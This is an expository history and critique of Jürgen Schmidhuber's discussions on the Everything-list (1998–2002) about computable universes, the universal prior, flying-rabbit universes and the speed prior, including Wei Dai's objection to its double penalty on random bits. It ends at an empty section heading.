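# Schmidhuber on the Everything-list: computable universes and the speed prior, 1998–2002

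## The mailing list and the program that runs every universe

The Everything-list is an internet mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, founded it in January 1998 and gave its first subscribers three papers as a starting point for discussion. One was *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. In it, he took "possible" to mean "computable" and argued that one short program could run every universe. He later joined the list and defended the argument there. From December 2000 he also held that universes that take long to compute are less probable than those that can be computed quickly.

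### How the list began

The list grew out of a conversation about God on Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Hal Finney, another cryptographer, had remarked there that the physical constants look narrowly tailored to life, which is one reason for believing in a creator. On 11 January 1998, in *algorithmic complexity of God*, Dai (1998) turned this into a question about computer programs: what is the shortest one that outputs the parameters of this universe? One kind of program stores the parameters and prints them. Another simulates the evolution of an intelligent being who works out which parameters would suit life like ours. If the shortest program is of the second kind, the simplest explanation of the parameters is that somebody chose them. If it is of the first kind, they are essentially random and have no simpler explanation.

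Finney (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, liked the approach but thought it explained the wrong thing. The exact values of the constants, measured to ever more decimal places, may contain a great deal of information. Finney wanted to explain only the fact that they fall within the range that permits life, which contains much less. He proposed comparing the sizes of theories that make life certain. One candidate was a primordial universe that gives rise to intelligent life, which then creates universes like ours. The other was the creation of all possible universes, with every variation on the parameters, which he guessed was "probably a pretty simple theory".

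The next day, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objected in the same thread that if all these worlds exist in equal numbers, we should not expect to find ourselves in one as orderly as ours (Bostrom 1998). For every such world there are countless others in which pink elephants, or flying rabbits in the list's later version, sometimes materialise out of nowhere. The objection assumes equal numbers, so someone who gives the orderly worlds more weight can escape it, but must then justify the weights.

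Schmidhuber's paper proposed such weights, but nobody in the thread had yet mentioned the paper. Early on 15 January Anders Sandberg (1998) posted the reference, commenting that the article might be relevant and was "quite fun". That afternoon Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, compared it with a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark. The two men had treated the same themes with different emphases, and neither cited the other. Dai also recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had mentioned the all-universes idea in his book *The Society of Mind* without knowing what to make of it. Dai was not sure that Extropians was the right place to continue the discussion, and said he was creating a new list.

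The announcement went out that evening, about twelve and a half hours after Sandberg's message. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, suggested five questions:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- What prior or posterior distribution is reasonable for the universe one is in?
- Why do we believe that past and future are both non-random, but the future more random than the past?
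- Before observing anything, should one expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many?
- How can we, and how should we, predict the future and "postdict" the past?

The announcement listed Schmidhuber's paper alongside Tegmark's *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* and Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. In the doomsday argument, one infers how soon humanity will end from one's own place in the sequence of human births. Dai opened his first thread on the new list, "basic questions", on 19 January, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

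### Short programs and probable outputs

In his second question, Dai asks for a prior, which is a set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence. Schmidhuber's prior comes from the theory of computation.

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Its programs and outputs are strings of bits (0s and 1s). Bits can encode a novel or a photograph and, under Schmidhuber's assumptions, the whole history of a universe.

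The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and nothing else. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it can't be much shorter than one that contains the whole record. A program that prints every possible string will eventually print the coin tosses too, but it does not count as a description of them because it also prints all the other strings.

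To get from lengths to probabilities, imagine that someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of length l is 2^-l. The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff–Levin distribution, gives each string s the total chance of hitting on a program for it:

P(s) = the sum of 2^-(length of p), over every program p that outputs s and then halts.

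A 10-bit program thus adds 1/1,024 to the probability of its output, 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program adds. The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no complete program is the beginning of another. This keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, removes the hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Suppose the 10-bit and 20-bit programs are the only candidates. Both print the same 100 bits, then the short program prints a 0, the long one prints a 1, and both halt. After the first 100 bits, an observer cannot rule out either program, so the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favor of the short one, and the observer should expect a 0 with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appears, the short program is ruled out and the long one has probability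 1. The combination of Bayesian reasoning with a prior based on program length is called Solomonoff induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so physicists, as Schmidhuber points out, cannot expect to find the most compact description of our universe. The probabilities also depend on the choice of machine. Schmidhuber calls that choice unimportant, because any universal machine can imitate any other if a fixed translating program, a compiler, is placed before the input. Switching machines therefore changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. But a 100-bit compiler allows a factor of 2^100, and in the toy example a change of machine could easily reverse the order of the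 two programs. The guarantee is useful only when the differences in complexity are much larger than the compiler's length.

### Running every program at once

The 1997 paper opens with a story about a Great Programmer whose "Big Computer" runs every possible universe from a single program. The Great Programmer is Schmidhuber's playful name for whoever or whatever runs the computation. He assumes that each possible universe evolves in discrete time steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at any given time. Members of the list soon disputed whether these assumptions leave out universes that ought to count.

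Schmidhuber's machine uses three symbols: 0, 1 and the comma. Commas in the output separate moments of a universe's history. The string before the first comma is the universe's initial state, its big bang, the string between the first and second commas is the next state, and so on. All possible programs can be listed from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length, starting with the empty program, then 0, 1 and the comma, then 00 and 01. Different programs may compute the same universe, and some universes are finite because their programs stop producing output. Schmidhuber says he does not know whether ours is finite.

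The Great Programmer cannot run the list one program at a time, because some programs never finish and the first of these would block every program after it. No general method can identify all of them in advance. Dovetailing avoids the problem by giving each program a share of the machine's steps. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on.

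| Program | Steps on which it runs | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 1/4 |
| 3rd | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 1/8 |
| 4th | 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 1/16 |

The tenth program first runs at step 512 and then gets one step in every 1,024. The hundredth first runs at step 2^99, a thirty-digit number. But every wait is finite, so the machine eventually reaches every time step of every computable universe.

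In 1997 Schmidhuber did not mind how slowly such a program runs. The Great Programmer is in no hurry, and creatures inside a universe experience only local time, so they cannot tell how many steps the Big Computer spends between one of their moments and the next. The speed prior, three years later, did take computing time into account. Bruno Marchal, a logician on the list, called such a program the universal dovetailer. In *Re: Turing vs math*, he described it as equivalent to the Great Programmer and stressed that the program is finite, although it runs forever.

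### Why all universes cost less than one

Schmidhuber's main claim, which he sums up as "More is less!", is that computing all universes takes less information than computing a single one picked arbitrarily. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself, which for c = 20 is fewer than one in a million. (Schmidhuber's version of the argument uses powers of three, because his alphabet includes a comma as well as 0 and 1.) Almost any particular string of a million bits therefore needs a program of nearly a million bits. But a program that prints all the million-bit strings can be a few lines long, because it only has to count from a million zeros up to a million ones.

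The same goes for universes that contain real noise. Schmidhuber grants that the equation governing the quantum wave function is short, but each collapse of the wave function to one outcome adds information that the equation did not contain. Suppose a thousand fifty-fifty events have occurred in a world. A program for that world alone needs about a thousand extra bits to record the outcomes. A program that computes all 2^1,000 variants needs neither those bits nor a random generator. Hugh Everett's "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome happens, follows as a by-product. In Schmidhuber's version, different programs print identical histories for a while and then diverge, so nothing really splits.

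Running every universe saves only program length, and dovetailing them takes a stupendous amount of computation. The program is also shorter only than one for an arbitrary universe, and ours may not be arbitrary. Schmidhuber suggests that what physicists take for noise could come from a short algorithm nobody has found. In that case a program for our universe alone might also be very short, and we could not conclude that the program for all of them is shorter. Even if it is, that does not show that the other universes exist. Here Schmidhuber appeals to taste, finding the set-up with all universes more attractive from an "esthetical point of view" that favours simple explanations.

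Running every universe also leaves Bostrom's elephant problem unsolved, since the same count shows that almost all universes are irregular. To address this, the paper uses the universal prior. By the coding theorem, a string's shortest programs account for its probability up to a constant factor. Our universe's history so far is compressible even if it contains true noise, because a program can encode likely next states with few bits and unlikely ones with many. The history could have been far noisier. Schmidhuber concludes that the algorithm behind it is probably short, and that the future will probably stay at least partly predictable.

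He adds that learning depends on this regularity. In most universes the past contains almost no information about the future, so experience is useless. But regularity alone is not enough. A universe whose history is an endless row of commas is perfectly regular but too simple to contain anyone who learns.

### Schmidhuber's years on the list

Schmidhuber was writing to the list by 8 March 1999 at the latest, when Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: delayed reply*, thanked four members for their recent messages and apologised for answering slowly. The 1997 paper went up on a public preprint server that April. On 25 October, in *Re: Turing vs math* (1999), he defended his prediction of a regular future, and on 11 November George Levy (1999), in *Re: Universal prior*, quoted him on many worlds. On 6 December 2000 Schmidhuber (2000), in *on formally describable universes and measures*, announced a second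 paper, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which introduced the speed prior. He answered a criticism of it on 18 December. The archived copy of that answer, *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2000), lacks the sender's name, but Dai (2000) replied the same day and quoted it under Schmidhuber's address. In February 2001 he was arguing with Marchal. Marchal (2001) answered him on the 15th, and an unsigned message of 20 February in the same thread is probably Schmidhuber's next message. He was still posting in August 2002, when he sent the abstract of a conference paper on the speed prior under the heading "colt", for computational learning theory. Marchal (2002), in *Re: colt*, replied on 13 August, and the thread's index lists a further message from Schmidhuber. In early September Russell Standish proposed the name "Schmidhuber II" for the version of Schmidhuber's theory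 with limited computing resources, and Dai (2002), in *Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications*, used the name on the 5th to discuss what that version implies for physics.

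## Which universes are possible, and why an orderly one is probable

Schmidhuber's machine can run only universes that have programs. Physicists usually describe ours with real numbers, most of which have no program. Programs are countable, meaning that they all fit on a single endless list, and so are the things they compute. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor showed that no list can hold every infinite sequence of bits. A sequence made by flipping the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on differs from every sequence on the list. The real numbers are uncountable for the same reason.

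### Can a dovetailer reach the real numbers?

In March 1999 a list member named Gilles asked why the universe should be N, the natural numbers, rather than R, the reals, or something even more complicated. Schmidhuber appealed to Occam's razor. He replied that R is "not the simplest thing compatible with what we know" and that he saw no evidence that anyone needs it.

Marchal thought the dovetailer already covered the reals. It generates every finite initial segment of every real number, so in his view it runs all computations with all real numbers as oracles, which are infinite outside sources of bits that a program can consult. Schmidhuber replied that each of these segments also begins a computable number. The binary segment 0.0110, for example, begins uncountably many reals, but one of them is 0.0110000…, which is 3/8. Every segment the program prints is the start of a fraction, and the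 program still cannot produce most reals.

The two men were still arguing about this on 27 January 2001, when Marchal (2001), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, agreed that his program does not enumerate the reals. By "generating" a real he had meant printing longer and longer pieces of it, and he allowed that the word might be a bad choice. His claim was about observers. Suppose a machine scans someone in Brussels, destroys the original and builds one copy in Washington and one in Moscow. The traveller cannot predict which city they will find themselves in, and would not notice if one copy woke up late. A dovetailer that never stops keeps recreating a person's present state at later and later steps. Marchal concluded that the person's uncertainty covers all those copies and every infinite history that passes through them. There are uncountably many such histories, although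 the machine has taken only finitely many steps at any time.

The reply of 20 February, probably Schmidhuber's, conceded nothing. It argued that any past is finite, and so at worst incompressible, and that dovetailing remains "forever limited to the countable realm". It also argued that if the probability of a reconstruction depends on when or where it happens, the traveller's uncertainty does too, whether or not they notice the delay.

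Both are right about the counting. A tree that forks in two at every step has countably many forks and uncountably many endless paths, and the dovetailer visits the forks. Schmidhuber's counting argument has no bearing on whether an observer should spread their expectations over forks or over paths.

### The case against nonalgorithmic theories

On 8 February 2001, in the middle of this dispute, Schmidhuber put his position in general terms in *Algorithmic TOEs vs Nonalgorithmic TOEs* (2001). (A TOE is a theory of everything. The archived copy lacks a sender, but John Mikes answered it the same day with "Dear Jürgen".) The argument runs roughly as follows:

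1. To predict the future, one needs a probability for each possible future, given the past.
2. An algorithmic theory admits only histories that a finite program computes, if necessary by running forever. It admits only probabilities that such a program can approximate as closely as one likes.
3. Anyone who assumes as many possible futures as there are real numbers has left the algorithmic theories behind.
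4. A book can completely describe an algorithmic theory, and no book can completely describe a nonalgorithmic one. Algorithmic theories are therefore simpler.
5. There is no evidence that they are too simple.
6. Things that nobody can describe do not exist. In any case, we have to ignore them.

So we should ignore nonalgorithmic theories.

One objection to the sixth step is that mathematicians can describe the real numbers adequately with axioms. Schmidhuber answers with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which applies to first-order theories, where "all" and "some" range over individual objects and never over sets of them. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which its axioms are true. According to the theorem, a first-order theory with an uncountable model also has a countable one. First-order axioms therefore cannot guarantee that what they describe is uncountable, and Schmidhuber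 concludes that our ideas of the continuum are vague and lack a "formal anchor".

Marchal (1999), in *RE: delayed reply*, had already explained to the mailing list why this looks paradoxical. If set theory has a model, it has a countable one, yet inside that model one can prove that some sets are uncountable. This is possible because an enumeration of such a set exists outside the model but not inside it. Marchal concluded that the size of an infinite set is relative to a model.

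The theorem doesn't show that uncountable collections don't exist, and as Schmidhuber uses it, its premise includes an uncountable model. An upward version of the theorem shows that first-order axioms for the natural numbers have uncountable models. If unintended models were a reason to reject R, they would be a reason to reject N too, which Schmidhuber wants to keep. Second-order axioms, which also range over sets, do single out the real numbers, but a sceptic can reply that they do so only by taking "all sets of numbers" for granted.

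The fourth step has a different problem. Schmidhuber himself observes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that a set can be describable in a sense even though most of its members are not. For example, "every infinite sequence of bits, with each bit a fair coin toss" fits on one line of a book, and the probabilities are very easy to compute. This theory counts as nonalgorithmic only because most of the histories it admits have no program of their own. A book can still describe the theory without describing each history.

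The remaining argument is Occam's razor, on which the paper mostly relies. Schmidhuber writes that we may believe in algorithmic theories until somebody shows that our universe would be impossible without incomputable numbers, or finds an even simpler explanation of everything. Stephen Hawking had seen no reason to give up continuum theories that had been so successful. Schmidhuber answers that physicists have only ever manipulated discrete symbols. That is true of their proofs, but a finite proof can be about an infinite thing. The argument gives a decent reason to leave indescribable things out of a theory. Schmidhuber also joins "those who claim" that such things do not exist, without further argument. Tegmark (2007) later moved in the same direction in *The Mathematical Universe*, hypothesizing that only computable and decidable structures exist.

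### Machines that may revise their output

Which universes are describable depends on the model of computation. The day after Schmidhuber's post, a member who appears in the archive only as "hpm" pointed out that nobody has proved Turing machines to be the most powerful model possible. Mathematicians have proved them equivalent to the other finite models proposed so far, but someone might still think of a stronger one. He gave two examples of stronger models, though he found both somewhat unsatisfactory. One was a Turing machine with an oracle for Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. Such a machine could solve the halting problem, which means it could tell which programs eventually stop. The other was a machine whose registers hold real numbers in full, so that a single operation could do work that would take a Turing machine forever.

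Schmidhuber replied that his new paper was largely about things no traditional Turing machine can compute. Traditional machines cannot change an output bit once they have printed it. He had introduced general Turing machines, which can revise their output. A finite program for such a machine describes an object if it computes that object and nothing else and changes each output bit only finitely many times, even if it runs forever.

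Because a general Turing machine can edit its earlier output, it can settle some questions that no halting program can. To find out whether a program halts, it prints 0, starts running the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. The answer on the tape is eventually right and stays right, though while it is still 0, nobody can tell whether it is final. The machine can compute Omega in a similar way, without an oracle. It starts from zero, dovetails all programs, and adds 2^-l whenever a program of length l halts. The total approaches Omega from below and every bit eventually settles, but no halting program can compute how long that takes.

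This also widened Schmidhuber's idea of a possible universe. In the paper he imagines a world whose nth apparently random event depends on whether the nth program halts. No computer could print that world's history without going back to correct earlier output, but the history is describable, so he counts the world as possible.

Schmidhuber proves that no general Turing machine can determine, even in this eventual sense, whether an arbitrary program's output will settle. If one could, somebody could use it to build a second machine that takes a program's text and checks whether the program settles when run on that text. The second machine would settle if the answer was "never settles" and flip a bit forever if the answer was "settles". When the second machine was run on its own text, either answer would therefore be wrong.

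That makes it hard to accept his claim that general Turing machines are "the ultimate in computability". A finite English sentence can define a string whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program settles and 0 if it doesn't. On the usual view of mathematics, that sentence picks out exactly one string, but no general Turing machine describes it. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the paper that logicians have looser notions of describability, but he deliberately stops short of them because he wants a process that produces the object. He applies the same standard to machines with real-valued registers, which he says add nothing as long as the registers hold finitely many digits at each finite time. But "hpm" had proposed registers without that restriction.

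### What a flying rabbit costs

Even if Schmidhuber is right about which universes are possible, many describable universes contain rabbits that pop out of the air and fly off. He does not expect such a rabbit because adding it makes the universe's program longer, and each extra bit halves the probability under the universal prior.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for an orderly universe like ours has 1,000 bits, and the shortest program for the same universe with one flying rabbit has 1,050. The orderly universe is then 2^50 times as probable, or about 1.1 quadrillion to one. These odds depend only on the 50-bit difference in length.

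Schmidhuber explained the link to prediction in October 1999. If two histories agree up to today and a rabbit appears overhead tomorrow in only one of them, the odds against the rabbit are the relative probabilities of the programs that compute the two complete histories. He added that the anthropic principle, the observation that we can only find ourselves where observers can exist, would not by itself explain why our universe stays orderly, because many complex universes start like ours and then become very irregular. James Higgo replied that our universe does become irregular in most branches, and that we don't notice because we don't survive there: "You 'die' billions of times every microsecond." That might explain why we see no fatal irregularities, but most people would survive a rabbit overhead and see it, so Schmidhuber's argument seems stronger.

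The odds of 2^50 to one are against a particular rabbit at a particular place and time, but the chance of any rabbit at all is higher. Suppose that 30 of the 50 extra bits are needed to interrupt the laws of nature and draw a rabbit, and the other 20 specify where and when. There are then 2^20 such universes, about a million, and their combined probability is 2^-30 times that of the orderly universe, or roughly one part in a billion. Rabbits remain rare only because of the 30 bits, since the bits for place and time cancel out when every possible setting of them gives another rabbit.

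Adding up probabilities in a similar way limits the general argument. A short program can run simple laws and keep reading new coin tosses forever as noise. Each endless history it can produce has probability zero, but together they have probability 2^-l, where l is the length of the program's fixed part. An orderly universe with a program of that length has the same probability. Schmidhuber accepts in the paper that, under his broader priors, there is a real chance of living in one of the most complex universes compatible with one's existence, and that Occam's razor is "only partially justified". If the noise only decides between outcomes that the laws allow, such a universe needn't contain the law-breaking events that the list called white rabbits.

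In January 2004 Jesse Mazer asked Finney why simple laws should be favoured. Only finitely many programs fall below any given limit on complexity and infinitely many lie above it, so if all programs were equally likely, the laws of nature should be more complex than any limit we choose. But infinitely many programs on a list cannot be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, not one. Schmidhuber had made this point in 2000 against Tegmark, who had suggested giving all mathematical structures equal weight. Some programs must therefore be more probable than others, though this doesn't yet prove that the short ones should be.

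### A machine on which the rabbit is cheap

In the discussion of October 1999 Finney observed that for any long program one can construct a different universal machine on which that program is very short. He could build one on which "a magical flying-rabbit universe is more probable than the one we live in". (He also objected that the program that runs every universe is itself very short. Schmidhuber replied that only programs that compute a single universe and nothing else count.)

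If the first bit of input is 0, Finney's machine prints the rabbit history from the example above. If the first bit is 1, it passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine, so it can run anything the ordinary machine can and is still universal. But the rabbit universe now needs a program of only 1 bit and the orderly one needs 1,001, so the odds are 2^1,000 to one in favour of the rabbit universe.

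Schmidhuber did not deny that such a machine exists. He answered with the invariance theorem, which puts the argument about compilers into a formula:

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c.

Here K_U(x) and K_T(x) are the complexities of x on a universal machine U and another machine T, and c is the compiler's length. "You can create a few exceptions to the rule," Schmidhuber wrote, "but you cannot bend the rule." On Finney's machine, almost every universe has nearly the same complexity as before, with an increase of one bit in the example.

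This is correct, but it doesn't remove the exception. Each pair of machines has its own constant, and no single constant is large enough for all pairs. In the example, the compiler from Finney's machine back to the ordinary one needs at least 1,049 bits, because it has to contain almost the whole description of the rabbit universe. That is far more than the 50-bit difference between the two universes, so the theorem doesn't determine their order.

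Experience does not settle the matter either. Schmidhuber remarked that every new day confirms the prediction of a regular future. But one could build Finney's machine around a history in which the rabbit first appears next Tuesday, and every day so far would have confirmed that history too. If no rabbit appears on Tuesday, the evidence refutes that history, but one could then build another machine around a history in which the rabbit appears on Wednesday.

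Schmidhuber's reply hints at a better answer. He says the rabbit machine would need millions of internal states, while the smallest universal machines need about ten. A rule that only small machines may set the prior would exclude the rabbit machine, but that rule is an extra assumption, and counting states is only one of several conventions for measuring a machine's size. The same difficulty affects a formal measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is also defined in terms of Turing machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that this measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of universal machine.

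### Standish's uniform measure

Russell Standish, who ran a high performance computing unit at the University of New South Wales, thought one could start with something simpler than a machine. In *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (Standish, July 1999), he suggested that every description in the ensemble is an infinite string whose first n bits carry information and whose remaining bits are "don't care" values. If all infinite strings are weighted equally, a world that needs n meaningful bits takes up 2^-n of them. This is the same weight that the universal prior gives to an n-bit program, but here it doesn't have to be assumed.

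By October 2001 this had become a quarrel. On the 29th, Standish (2001) argued in *Re: Predictions & duplications* that the Great Programmer's program is not the simplest starting point, because it has a complexity of a few hundred bits. He said that the set of all descriptions, which "simply exist without being generated", has zero complexity, and that the simplest prior is the uniform one. Schmidhuber had asked what the zero information was relative to, since any traditional definition of information needs a formal description method, such as a Turing machine. Standish answered that it was zero relative to anything, and that one needs only a procedure that sorts descriptions into classes with the same meaning, which could be a Turing machine or a neural network.

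They seem to have been measuring information differently. If information is measured by how many possibilities a statement excludes, the set of all descriptions contains none, because it excludes nothing. The set does contain some information if the measure is the length of the instructions for producing it, since a program that prints every string needs at least a few instructions.

They also accused each other of not understanding measures. Standish complained of "an enormous confusion between measure and probability distribution", and Schmidhuber told him to read an introductory textbook. A probability distribution on a countable set gives each member its own share, and the shares add up to 1. On the finite strings, or any other infinite list, these shares cannot all be equal, for the reason that sank Mazer's equally likely programs. A measure gives weights to sets. For infinite sequences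 of bits it is enough, as *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) sets out, to give each finite beginning x a weight μ(x), such that

μ(empty string) = 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x).

The uniform measure assigns probability 2^-t to every beginning of t bits. The two one-bit beginnings get 1/2 each, the four two-bit beginnings get 1/4 each, and so on. The probabilities for each length add up to 1 and so form a distribution, which is what Schmidhuber had in mind when he called measures sets of related probability distributions. But any single infinite sequence has measure zero, so the measure can't be described by listing a positive probability for each sequence.

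A uniform measure therefore exists, as Standish said, and he pointed out that the textbook Schmidhuber had cited contains the construction. But Schmidhuber was right that such a measure does not assign probabilities to individual universes.

Neither point explains why the world is orderly. Sequences drawn from the uniform measure are noise if they are read directly as histories. The next bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever came before, so nobody could learn anything. Order appears only when something reads the bits. In Standish's version, the observer reads them and ignores everything after the first n bits. In Schmidhuber's version, a machine reads them as programs, which are supplied by coin tosses and so are also drawn from the uniform measure. Standish did without the machine but still needed a reader, and one can imagine a reader for whom a few bits are enough to mean a world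 with flying rabbits.

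## The speed prior and Wei Dai's objection to it

Every prior discussed so far weights programs by their length in bits, regardless of how long they run. A program that needs a trillion years to print the next second of a universe's history gets the same weight as an equally short one that needs a microsecond. Schmidhuber's brother Christof, a theoretical physicist, complained in 1997 that the first paper on computable universes left time out. Schmidhuber says this prompted the section of *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that introduces the speed prior. The first version of that paper is dated 30 November 2000, and Schmidhuber announced it to the list on 6 December. He devoted a conference paper to the speed prior, *The Speed Prior*, in 2002.

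### Computing everything in phases

The speed prior is built on a quicker way of running all programs, which Schmidhuber calls FAST. He adapted it from a search method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length l, up to a length of i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps. In the next phase it starts all of them again with twice as many steps each, and adds the programs that are one bit longer. Phase 3 looks like this:

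| Program length | Programs | Steps for each | Steps in all | Added to S(x) by each program that prints x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 |

Phase i of FAST takes i × 2^i steps, so phase 3 takes 24, and each late phase takes about twice as long as the one before it. The 1997 dovetailer is much slower for most programs. The hundredth program on a list of binary programs has 6 bits. The 1997 dovetailer first runs it at step 2^99, while FAST runs it in phase 6, within the first 642 steps.

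The last column of the table comes from the definition of the speed prior, S:

S(x) = the sum, over i = 1, 2, 3, …, of 2^-i × S_i(x)

S_i(x) = the sum of 2^-l(p), over every program p that prints x in phase i.

Here l(p) is the length of p, and "prints x" means that the program's output begins with x. Each phase has half the weight of the one before.

A 10-bit program that needs 8 steps to print x first gets them in phase 13, because 2^(13−10) = 8. In that phase it adds 2^-13 × 2^-10 = 2^-23. It prints x again in every later phase, which adds another 2^-23 in total. Up to a constant factor, any program of length l that prints x in t steps adds 2^-2l / t.

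The number of the first phase in which x appears is, after rounding up, its Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p, x), over every program p that prints x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs. By this yardstick one extra bit of program is as bad as a doubling of the running time. Schmidhuber concludes that anyone who believes in the speed prior should expect the future with the lowest Levin complexity.

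In his formula, though, an extra bit of program length divides a program's contribution to S(x) by 4, while a doubling of the running time divides it only by 2. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps and a 110-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps both score 120, but the first adds about 2^-220 to S(x) and the second about 2^-230. The shorter, slower program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight.

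Schmidhuber motivates the definition with a postulate that all outputs that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should together have a probability inversely proportional to t. In the formula, the phases after the tenth have a combined weight of 2^-10, so everything that FAST has not printed by the end of phase 10 has a total probability of at most 1/1,024. Schmidhuber (2003) restated the postulate in *The New AI*, making the probability "at most inversely proportional" to t.

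Schmidhuber defends the speed prior by arguing that even a Great Programmer has limited resources, would pick the fastest method, and is less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, the text of a later lecture, he adds that most of the data generated on an ordinary computer take microseconds to compute and very few take days. These arguments support some penalty for slowness, but they don't show that it should be 1/t rather than, say, 1/t², and the first assumes that the Great Programmer has motives. The speed prior does have one clear technical advantage, which is that a program that halts can compute it to any desired accuracy, while no program can do this for the universal prior.

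### Why a random bit costs a factor of four

On 17 December 2000 Dai wrote that he had just read the paper and found it strange that the speed prior seemed to give an incompressible string of n bits a probability of about 2^-2n, when all the earlier candidate priors gave it about 2^-n. He understood why one would favour strings that are fast to compute, but not why random strings should be "much more unlikely than they have to be". He suspected that this was why the speed prior predicted a universe run by a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random although a fixed rule determines every bit.

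The extra factor is easiest to see in a procedure called GUESS, which Schmidhuber gives as another way of producing outputs with these probabilities:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, allow the machine 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine. Whenever the program asks for another bit, toss the coin to supply it and cut the allowance in half.
3. Stop when the machine has used up its allowance.

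A random n-bit string has no program much shorter than n bits. The chance that the tosses supply the right n bits is 2^-n. By then the procedure has halved the allowance n times, so the allowance must have started 2^n times as large. The chance of that is roughly another 2^-n. The product is roughly 2^-2n, and the actual running time lowers it a little further.

Suppose a world contains 10 random bits, which could turn out in 1,024 ways. If each outcome has probability 2^-10, relative to the program for the laws, the probabilities add up to 1, so the randomness does not reduce the world's total probability. If each has probability 4^-10, about one in a million, they add up to only 1/1,024. With 20 random bits, that total falls to about one in a million.

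Schmidhuber replied the next day that Dai's account was "not quite true", because the speed prior "just predicts the pseudorandom number generator is also fast". Even the most general priors in his paper give vanishing probability to truly random universes. Those priors still allow pseudorandom universes whose pattern takes too long to compute for anyone ever to detect it, but the speed prior makes such universes improbable. He added that infinite random strings make no sense from a computational point of view, since they would take uncountable resources.

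Dai answered within hours that this did not address the question. Under the other priors each random universe is very improbable too, but there are enough of them to offset this. He asked Schmidhuber to compare two ways a program could begin. Beginning X implements the laws of our universe and reads the rest of its input as random bits, one for each chance event. Beginning Y implements the same laws but treats the rest of its input as a pseudorandom generator, which it runs to get those bits. X is presumably a little shorter.

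To put numbers on this, let X have 1,000 bits and Y 1,020, let one suitable generator have 30 bits, and let n chance events occur. Leaving running time aside, the totals are:

| | Universal prior | Speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| X with every possible sequence of n random bits | 2^-1000 | 2^-(2000+n) |
| Y with the 30-bit generator | 2^-1050 | 2^-2100 |

Under the universal prior, X stays ahead of Y no matter how many chance events there are, but under the speed prior, Y takes the lead after 100 events, and each further event doubles that lead. This happens because the speed prior penalizes X twice for each random bit, not because of running time.

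Both priors would favour the generator once somebody had found it. If a known 30-bit program correctly gave the outcomes of 1,000 chance events, the universal prior would assign it 2^-1050, compared with the 2^-2000 that X gives that one sequence. The priors differ on whether to expect such a generator before anyone has found it.

Dai thought the expectation had an absurd consequence. If a short generator lies behind all apparent randomness, one could theoretically compute the entire history of the universe from the information in a single tea leaf. The leaf would contain far more apparently random detail than there are bits in the universe's program, so in principle that detail would be enough to identify the program. This probably did not worry Schmidhuber. His paper already describes, among the consequences of his broader priors, a world in which a finite program is responsible for everything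 and free will is in a sense an illusion.

Still, his reply does not answer the objection, because Dai had asked about the total probability of all random universes and Schmidhuber gave the probability of each one. He could have given a better answer from his assumption that our universe's whole history, including its future, has a finite program. If chance events go on forever, X needs an endless input and so is not a finite program, while Y with its generator is one. On that assumption, the apparent randomness must be pseudorandom whatever the penalty per bit. But this conclusion follows from the assumption, and the factor of 4 still has no justification.

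When Schmidhuber revised the paper, he still penalized program length twice and did not explain why. In version 2, dated 20 December, he thanks Dai among others for comments and adds the argument that a Great Programmer is less likely to run searches that need more computation. The procedure in *The New AI*, three years later, still halves the time limit with every new bit.

### A speed prior that charges once

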